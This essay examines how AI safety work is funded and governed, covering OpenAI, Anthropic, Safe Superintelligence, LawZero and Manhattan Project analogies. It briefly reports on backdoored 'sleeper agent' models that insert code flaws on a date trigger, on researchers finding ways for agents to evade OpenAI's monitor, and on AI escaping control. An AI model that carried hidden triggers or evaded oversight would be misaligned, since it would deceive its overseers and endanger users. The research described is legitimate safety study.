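In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate safety more deeply into its work. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

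A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never come close to getting its 20 percent. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more GPUs. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. Leike's signed complaint supports the sources' account of a shortage but gives no percentage.

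The wording also gave OpenAI a lot of discretion over how much computing power to supply and when. It could have supplied a fifth of its 2023 computing power every year, spread that amount over four years, or left most of it until the end. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its ten months without technically breaking the promise, though after it dissolved the team, it was hard to see how it would ever keep the promise. Even if OpenAI had supplied the full amount every year, that amount would have been a shrinking share of a growing total. If a company's total computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of the 2023 total is only 2.5 percent of the 2026 total.

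The pledge had no schedule or published accounts, and no outsider could demand the chips. The managers who divided the GPUs also had products to launch. This suggests that a funder who wants a reserved budget to survive should put it where the rest of the company can't take it. It doesn't show that a large company can't fund safety research, and OpenAI has continued to publish some. Sutskever later founded a company with no products to compete for its chips, and Leike joined Anthropic.

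### Why Anthropic wanted to build the strongest models

Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's approach in 2013, later led research at OpenAI. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic argued that a safety organisation needs to work on models at the frontier:

1. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its makers, may appear only in very capable models.
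2. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticise another, work only if the models are good enough to understand the task.
3. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and researchers can't find out without a large one.
4. Large models are so expensive that an organisation has to sell products to pay for them.

Anthropic also hoped that a company at the frontier could influence regulators and rivals. It conceded that its work might speed up AI development. Partly for this reason, it delayed releasing an early version of its model Claude that it had finished training in 2022.

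The first three claims are reasonable, and the history of deep learning supports the third. But they show only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that they need to train them. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, have studied several companies' models without training any. Anthropic can fairly answer that such access depends on the owner's permission, and that an outsider can rarely change how a company trains its next model. But this makes the argument about influence, which a company in this industry has only while it keeps up with the others.

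*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a hostile essay, argues that the people who warned about AI have mostly produced more of it. It traces a line from Yudkowsky's arguments to DeepMind's early investors, then to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute's former critic, got a seat on its board. Anthropic later received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the same movement. Landau-Taylor says he asked two of the movement's leaders in 2013, including the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might start a race, and that both found this entirely plausible.

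The emails support his account of the motives. Altman wanted to beat Google, Musk wanted to beat DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted a more careful company than OpenAI. Each group saw itself as the responsible one, which is the problem Wei Dai described. It is harder to say how much this changed the timing of AI development, since Google already had the money, the chips and many of the researchers. Without OpenAI, Google might have released its chatbots later, or a company less worried about safety might have taken OpenAI's place.

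### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training or releasing more capable models until they were. This was the strongest available evidence that Anthropic would behave differently from its competitors, because the company had said in advance when it would let them get ahead.

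Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk. Kaplan's reasoning follows from the founding argument. If the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, that company shouldn't leave just when AI becomes dangerous. But anyone could have made the same argument in 2023. A promise to pause is useful to outsiders only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition intensified.

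On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. *The Next Web* reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do, so the signatures mainly show that many people reject its description of itself. Anthropic's best reply is still its founding argument that other companies would build the same thing with less care, which may be true but would only make it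 safer than its rivals, not safe.

Twelve days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

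Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. One would expect a small effect if rivals keep training and Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay.

The estimate gives Kaplan some support, since a pause by one company seems to give the world very little extra time. It also weakens the charge that Anthropic's participation drives the race, although a company that left for good might have a larger effect than one that stopped for six weeks. The delay could still be worthwhile for reasons that a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive would not capture. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft, and a leading company's example might make it easier for others to agree to a longer pause.

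### Who can overrule the managers?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no parent charity. It created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees would choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Landau-Taylor notes that one of the first trustees, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, resigned within months to avoid conflicts of interest. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a way to correct mistakes in an untested design.

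| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity or trust | The Foundation appoints and removes directors, and its safety committee can halt a release | The trust chooses directors, under a plan for it to choose most of them |
| Investors | They have no formal control, but the company depends on their money | They elect the other directors, and a large enough majority can change the trust |
| Outside evaluators | Four groups can inspect and publish but cannot stop a launch | METR staff can inspect and publish but cannot stop a launch |

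OpenAI's Foundation appears to have more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, because its committee can halt a release without first dismissing anyone. When the restructuring took effect, however, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overruling themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, but they can act only through the directors they choose. Neither body has publicly forced its company to cancel a major model, so there is no better test of either than OpenAI's five-day leadership crisis in 2023.

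Investors will probably have more influence from now on. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, and *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's at $965 billion. Anthropic has since completed its sale. Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety before profit, but a long pause could now cost pension funds, employees and the directors' own colleagues hundreds of billions of dollars.

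The evaluators have no veto, but they can find things the managers have missed. In October 2026 two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, reported on their three-week test of the system OpenAI had used that July to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, but it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Also in October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block them. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it remove confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, whom a bank can't send home, these evaluators are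 there because the companies invited them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

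The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he added that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be largely true. A company with very valuable secrets needs rules about what employees may disclose, and a researcher who works with outside evaluators could break them in good faith or on purpose. The public evidence doesn't settle what the three disclosed, whether colleagues had done the same without punishment, or whether a manager wanted to be rid of critics. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is some evidence against the idea that it wanted to shut the evaluators out, but weaker evidence of whether it will tolerate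 employees who tell them more than management would like.

The dismissals do show that OpenAI itself wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. Evaluators who visit for a few weeks depend on employees to tell them where to look, and those employees now know that they can be fired for misjudging what they may say.

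## Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after his Superalignment team at OpenAI lost out to other teams for chips. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, launched a non-profit called LawZero. Both organisations are small, but only Safe Superintelligence presents its small size as an advantage.

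### One goal and one product

Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product" in its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*. It says a "lean, cracked team" would avoid the distractions of management and product launches, and that short-term commercial pressure would not affect its safety work. The company plans to make AI more capable as fast as it can while keeping safety ahead. The statement gives no way to measure whether safety is ahead and doesn't name anyone who could stop the work if safety fell behind.

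In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that a small company could compete. He said the big companies have far more computing power but use much of it to serve customers, so their advantage in research is smaller than it looks. He added that important ideas have often needed little hardware at first. In 2012, he and two colleagues trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made deep learning famous, on two GPUs.

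This is a good argument about finding a method, but a superintelligence would probably need far more hardware than the first demonstration. Sutskever seems to agree. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment in July, he said his company had research "worthy of scaling up" and needed a big computer to do it.

Investors have funded Safe Superintelligence on the strength of Ilya Sutskever's record. The company was three months old and had 10 employees when it raised its first $1 billion, as Peers noted in *What SSI’s $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia has also invested an undisclosed amount, which Bloomberg reported to be $5 billion, according to Verdict. That would bring the total to about $8 billion, although SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*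 (2026) put it at more than $7 billion. The staff has grown to only about 50.

Safe Superintelligence had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's forecast *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Gavin Baker, one of the company's investors, had said that its first model would appear in August, but it didn't. FutureSearch estimates a 40 percent chance that the company will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

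Its method is nearly as obscure. Sutskever has said that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Outside experts quoted by Globes guessed that the company's model keeps learning while people use it, whereas the internal settings of most current models stay fixed after training. If they are right, safety testing would be harder, because a model might behave differently after passing a test.

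Safe Superintelligence has not announced any charity, trust or outside evaluator with power over its managers. Sutskever became chief executive in 2025, when his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. The company has no customers to put pressure on it, but Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pushing for progress towards a product. Nvidia says it got "rare access" to the research before it invested. Nvidia had a reason to look carefully, but it also sells the chips that the company will use, and it could have found the business promising even if the research was unsafe.

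Sutskever has become less committed to working in private until the end. He told Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and letting people see it in advance. A small team would then be less likely to face a choice between trusting its own checks and never launching, but only if outsiders get enough time and access to find problems between releases.

### LawZero's guardrail

LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio expected the money to cover about 18 months of basic research. By January 2026 the Gates Foundation was also supporting LawZero.

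LawZero chose to be a non-profit to keep commercial and government pressure from compromising its work. Bengio wanted to demonstrate a method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading models. He thought this scale was necessary because an AI that guards another AI must be at least as intelligent as the one it guards.

Bengio and colleagues described the method, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a few months before the launch. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would be designed to explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A company could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an AI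 agent proposes and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

The difficult case is an action that looks safe on the most likely theory but dangerous on another. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and a partly different group proposed a cautious rule for this case. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm if that theory is true, then acts as if the theory with the highest product were correct.

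Suppose theory A is 90 percent likely and implies a 1 percent chance of harm, while theory B is 10 percent likely and implies a 60 percent chance. The average chance of harm is 6.9 percent, which a guardrail with a 10 percent limit would allow. But multiplying each theory's likelihood by its chance of harm gives a higher result for B (0.06 against 0.009), so the cautious guardrail uses B's 60 percent estimate and blocks the action.

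Once the true theory is the most probable one, the rule guarantees that the guardrail won't underestimate the danger, because any theory with a higher product must imply at least as much harm. This guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. If nobody, including the AI, has thought of the way an action could go wrong, the estimate of harm can be too low. Calculating the probabilities for a realistic set of theories is also very hard, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

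A Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's "tool", and someone could easily turn it into an agent, as Tallinn warned about tools. LawZero would therefore need to control who could use a powerful version and for what.

In January 2026 LawZero announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, with Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among its members. LawZero is a non-profit, so no shareholder can demand a product from it. But OpenAI was also a non-profit until it needed more computing power than donors would pay for, and Bengio's plan will eventually require similar spending. Whoever pays for the full-sized guardrail may want a say in how it works.

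LawZero is easier to assess than Safe Superintelligence because any mathematician can check the argument in its founders' papers for mistakes. But those papers are theoretical and do not show a Scientist AI successfully guarding a frontier model.

### Goertzel's team of 33

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, worked out the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress towards it. He had nearly finished a 900-page book about his design, CogPrime, and estimated that he and his colleagues had implemented about 40 percent of the design in free software called OpenCog. The next goal was an AI with roughly the abilities of a toddler, in a robot or a virtual world.

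Goertzel wanted about 10 programmers for the AI itself, 5 to make the software run well on many machines, 10 people to work on robots and virtual worlds, and 8 to test, document and manage the project. At $130,000 each, the 33 people would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to include hardware and an office. He expected the AI toddler to take about five years, so the whole project would cost $25 million. In a cheaper country it might cost $10 million.

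| | Goertzel's plan | Safe Superintelligence | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | About 50 | More than a dozen at launch |
| Money | $25 million over five years | About $8 billion raised since 2024 | About $30 million at launch |
| Money per person | $760,000 | $160 million | Roughly $2 million |
| Intended result | An AI toddler | A safe superintelligence | A guardrail for other AIs |

Goertzel's budget left about $700,000 a year for computers and the office together. Safe Superintelligence could pay 50 people $2 million a year each for 80 years with the money it has raised, so most of that money is presumably for computing power.

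AI became more expensive to build because the methods changed. Goertzel expected programmers to write most of the mind's structure, and he believed the computers of 2010 were good enough to run it. With deep learning, a fairly short program acquires most of its abilities during training, and researchers found that results kept improving with more computing power and data. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold over a five-year project. Staff also became expensive, accounting for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

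Goertzel never got to test his estimate properly. In 2017 his company SingularityNET raised $36 million by selling digital tokens, more than he had asked for, but the money was for both research and an online marketplace for AI services. OpenCog did not produce the toddler on his schedule. He had complained that funders wanted an impressive demonstration before paying for the work needed to produce one. LawZero may face this problem when it asks for a frontier-sized computer, whereas Sutskever's earlier successes let him avoid it.

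### Do small teams have newer ideas?

The best-known evidence that they do is *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. The three researchers examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to see whether each had replaced earlier work or built on it.

For papers, they looked at what later authors cited. If a paper changes its field, later authors should cite it without citing the older work it relied on. The disruption score is

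D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *b* is the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If *a* is 6 and *b* and *c* are both 2, D is 0.4. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

As teams grew from 1 member to 50, the typical paper fell by 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking, while patents fell by 30 and software by 50. A paper by one author was as likely as a paper by five to be among the most cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. The pattern remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, so it isn't just that original people prefer to work alone. But the same scientist may join a large team for one kind of problem and work alone on another, in which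 case making the team smaller wouldn't make the work more original.

Wang and Evans later reported that small teams that acknowledged money from several major government agencies were an exception, no more disruptive than large ones. The agencies may choose safe projects, or applicants may propose what they think a committee will like. A funder that wants new ideas may therefore need to change how it chooses projects as well as the size of the teams.

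Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025) that the disruption score falls when authors write longer reference lists, even if science is just as original as before. In the example above, if two of the six authors who cited only the new paper also cite one of its references as a courtesy, *a* and *b* both become 4 and D drops from 0.4 to 0, although nobody's opinion of the paper has changed. When Petersen and his colleagues accounted for such effects, the link between larger teams and lower disruption was very small, and it reversed for teams of eight or more.

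So the study gives only weak support to Sutskever's preference for a small staff. It also covered small teams in general, very few of which had billions of dollars to spend on computers.

### The case against the lone genius

In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that AI might seem difficult mainly because people were still confused about it. He wanted to find bright enough researchers and let them work without having to justify a grant every two years. He did not think a government could solve the problem by adding "warm bodies" or "warm computers". He later wrote that science seems to progress at a nearly constant rate regardless of how many scientists there are.

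*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 LessWrong post, argues that people find such stories too easy to believe. Our ancestors lived in small bands, where one person could be responsible for a major achievement, and fiction still gives most teams a single scientist who can do everything. Some people think Einstein invented the atomic bomb, although he supplied only some early theory and more than 100,000 people worked on the bomb. Scientists now share Nobel Prizes more often than they used to, and single-author papers have become rare in many fields.

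The post's author agrees with Yudkowsky that ten more years usually help more than ten times as many researchers. The two disagree about why progress hasn't accelerated. Yudkowsky suspects additional scientists contribute very little, while the author thinks they contribute a lot but the problems keep getting harder. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Either explanation could account for that number. But chip companies pay these researchers and compete fiercely, so they would probably have noticed if 17 out of every 18 were useless.

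Muehlhauser replied that the easiest way to build AGI was probably to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem". He expected the result to be a clumsy assembly of parts that would be hard to make Friendly. He hoped MIRI and its allies might still finish first, because the work needed rare philosophical talent that Google and governments weren't looking for. The leading companies have since taken something like the path he feared, and have made more progress that way than MIRI did through philosophy.

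### New ideas and missed mistakes

A disruption score measures how later authors use an idea, so someone who finds a fatal flaw in a design before anyone builds it gets no credit. In safety research, that person may be more valuable than the designer.

Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?*, put nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent them to reviewers for a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine, or 29 percent. If every error were equally easy to find and the reviewers worked independently, ten reviewers together would miss only about 3 percent of the errors.

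Some real errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 56 percent chance of noticing an obvious error and a 2 percent chance of noticing an obscure one, and half the errors are obscure. The average is still 29 percent, but ten reviewers would now miss about 41 percent of the errors, nearly all of them obscure. A hundred similar reviewers would still miss about 7 percent. Illegible safety problems are like the obscure errors, and people with the same training and assumptions may all overlook the same ones. Adding a few reviewers who think differently could help more than adding many similar ones.

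This weakens the case for a small team more than the research on disruption strengthens it. Even if small teams are better at inventing alignment methods, somebody still has to spend years trying to break them, and that work is easier to divide among many people. A small team can get this help without hiring anyone if it publishes enough for outsiders to test, as LawZero's founders have begun to do. Safe Superintelligence relies on its own team of about 50 people, and any investors it chooses to let in, to find the flaws in its work.

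## The Manhattan Project as a model for state funding

At its peak in the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 people, about 2,600 times as many as Safe Superintelligence does now. People who want a government to pay for advanced AI often cite the project as proof that a state can buy a technical breakthrough. Some want to spend the money on safety, and others want their country to build AGI before China does.

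### What the wartime project was

The US Army took over the atomic bomb programme in the summer of 1942. That September it put Leslie Groves in charge, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. His scientists exploded their first bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, two scholars of the history and philosophy of science, puts this at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. Adjusting for prices understates the effort, because the American economy was much smaller then. According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the project took 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year, equivalent to about $84 billion a year in modern terms.

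More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4 percent. AI companies today similarly spend far more on data centres than on researchers.

Groves didn't know which technical route would work, so he paid for several at once. Oak Ridge separated uranium by three methods and eventually ran them in sequence, because none produced enough alone. Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs. In July 1944 its scientists found that the simpler one, which fired one piece of material into another, would fail with plutonium from Hanford's reactors. A small group was already working on the other design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved much of the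 staff onto it. If Los Alamos had worked only on the simpler design, Hanford's plutonium would probably have been useless in 1945.

Groves answered to the Secretary of War and a small committee. Most workers knew only what their own jobs required, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy worked better against Americans than against the Soviet Union, whose spies included the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs. Belfield thinks the Soviets were able to build a bomb within four years of the war only because they had stolen so much from the project.

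### Hammond's project for AI safety

In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, called for a new Manhattan Project in *Politico*. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected a weak form of AGI in 2026, and he thought ordinary rule-making was too slow for that. He gave the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). His project would do five things:

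1. Bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and stop racing one another.
2. Build government data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous AI could not escape onto the internet.
3. Compel the companies to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models in those data centres.
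4. Let academics and other outside scientists study the inner workings of large models.
5. Give the government its own computers for training models, to protect sensitive data and as a hedge against corporate power.

Officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the work and sort AI research into tiers, as biologists do with laboratories that handle germs.

| Tier | Work in this tier | Rule |
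|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work with existing models, including nearly all products | Companies carry on as before |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies disclose their plans, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the finished model private |
| Red | The largest and riskiest training runs | Companies may do this only in secure government data centres |

Hammond argued that the government could easily afford an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, while the Manhattan Project had cost $24 billion by his inflation-adjusted estimate, or 120 times as much. He called the $24 billion "pocket change", about a sixth of what the government had lost to fraudulent unemployment claims during the pandemic. Even several billion dollars, he argued, would let the government train models that no company could yet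 afford, and researchers could study their abilities years before such models reached the market.

The head start would not have lasted long. If the cost of the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues estimated, companies would go from spending $200 million on a run to spending $5 billion in under four years and $24 billion in about five and a half. The largest technology companies now spend so much on data centres that a government would need a much bigger budget than Hammond had in mind to see further ahead than they do.

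Hammond's argument about what companies leave undone has held up better. Nobody makes money from a training run with no commercial use, or from a model that performs worse but is easier to understand, so he wanted the state to pay for both. He also wanted researchers to deliberately train AIs to behave badly and study the results, which he thought was too risky for a private company. Many of the new data centres would mainly support interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This takes a lot of labour, and few outsiders have full access to large models. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, only about 1,000 got an explanation that covered at least 80 percent of their behaviour.

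Companies have since done some of this work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. So Hammond was wrong that private firms wouldn't do such research, but he may still be right that they do too little of it. A company that finds a way to make AI safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Safety researchers inside a company also have to compete with its products for chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

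### A project to reach AGI first

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a different Manhattan Project, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multi-year government contracts, and the Defense Department would give its highest priority rating to what they needed. The recommendation did not mention safety.

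Hammond would bar companies from starting their riskiest training runs outside a government site, whereas the Commission would pay them to start sooner. Hammond also wanted the state to build models far more powerful than companies could afford, and he accepted some risk that one of them would turn out to be a superintelligence. He preferred to find this out under controlled conditions, and thought that a bad enough result might give people good reason to shut everything down. But the two projects might need much the same buildings and chips, so a later president who inherited Hammond's data centres could just as easily use them for the Commission's race.

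### Known physics

A crash programme is a good way to spend money when people already know roughly what to do. Martin and Halina argue that this was true of the bomb but not of AI. By 1942 physicists had spent about half a century on the atom and had worked out the essential principles of fission. The remaining problems were hard but clear, such as how to separate enough uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238. Everyone knew what success would look like, and after the first test nobody doubted they had achieved it. AI researchers, by contrast, don't understand the principles behind intelligence or agree on how they would recognise AGI.

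Martin and Halina make the bomb sound easier to build than it was. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago didn't produce the first nuclear chain reaction until December 1942, three months after Groves took command. The trouble with plutonium came as a surprise in 1944. The project could survive such surprises because it funded several routes to a bomb.

AI has also changed since Martin and Halina wrote in 2019. Companies can now reliably make more capable models by adding computing power and data, so building AGI looks more like an engineering problem than it did. Companies have also spent on a scale that Martin and Halina doubted anyone would reach in peacetime. Their paper mentioned the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion.

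The analogy therefore fits the Commission's race better than Hammond's safety project. Nobody has a comparable method for making a superintelligence safe, and no test could prove that one worked, as the explosion in New Mexico did for the bomb, because an AI might behave well only until it had escaped human control. Hammond can answer that his project was meant to produce knowledge and didn't need to end with a finished superintelligence. Governments know how to fund secure data centres, access to models for outside scientists, and tests of several approaches to interpretability. But that would be closer to a large research programme than to the Manhattan Project, and Hammond can't use the bomb's success to predict that it will work.

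Martin and Halina do see one strong similarity, that the experts may not control what they build. In 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and predicted an arms race. Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, organised a petition that 70 scientists signed, but it never reached Truman. Hammond wanted alignment researchers to help set his project's priorities, and perhaps to run it. The physicists also had a good deal of influence over how to build the bomb, but much less over how it was used.

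### Racing a rival who isn't racing

Szilard had tried for years to keep the chain reaction secret, but then helped persuade the American government to pursue a bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. Belfield argues that there was no real race. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme because it would have taken three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

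Belfield's other case is Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In the late 1950s Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks at RAND on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 a new estimate was four, when the United States had about 40. Belfield fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake about China and call for an American sprint to AGI when China isn't sprinting.

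One commenter objected that this was hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the result would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the project. Another pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited him, and that governments also make the opposite mistake, as when American officials expected the Soviets to need ten years to build a bomb. Belfield largely agreed with both. He accepted that the scientists were arguably right to begin, and said he meant the stories as a warning, not as a claim about how often such mistakes happen.

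An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. The table gives the chance of a disaster in each situation.

| | The rival is racing | The rival isn't racing |
|---|---|---|
| We sprint | 20% | 10% |
| We don't sprint | 40% | 5% |

If there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is racing, sprinting leads to disaster 13 percent of the time and holding back 15.5 percent, so sprinting is slightly better. Below a 20 percent chance, holding back is better. A government that could find out whether the rival is racing before choosing would face a risk of only 9.5 percent, so on these numbers good intelligence reduces the risk more than sprinting does. The table assumes that the rival won't react, but a sprint might frighten it into racing or give it something to steal.

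Learning that a rival has no programme helps only if people are then willing to stop. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme and left Los Alamos. He was the only scientist who resigned for this reason, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why. According to one of Belfield's commenters, his colleagues had the same information anyway. By then they had spent years on the bomb and had nearly finished it.

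### Sabotage

Even a rival that isn't racing to build AGI might try to stop a country that is. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against a Manhattan Project for AGI on these grounds. If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence that it might lose control of or could use to dominate other states, those states would have good reason to act before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect it to deter bids for dominance, and advise governments to make the threats clear enough that nobody starts a war by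 mistake.

The Second World War offers some precedent for sabotaging a rival's programme. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which made heavy water for German nuclear research. The German programme was nowhere near a bomb, which suggests that governments could misjudge which rivals to sabotage as easily as which to race.

Vemork was producing heavy water again within months after it was sabotaged, and sabotage might delay an AI project even less, because developers can keep copies of a model in several places and restart training elsewhere. China would also have to consider how the United States would respond to an attack on its territory. If Chinese leaders expected sabotage to fail and provoke severe retaliation, the threat of sabotage wouldn't deter an American project. But a state that believed its survival was at stake might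 attack anyway.

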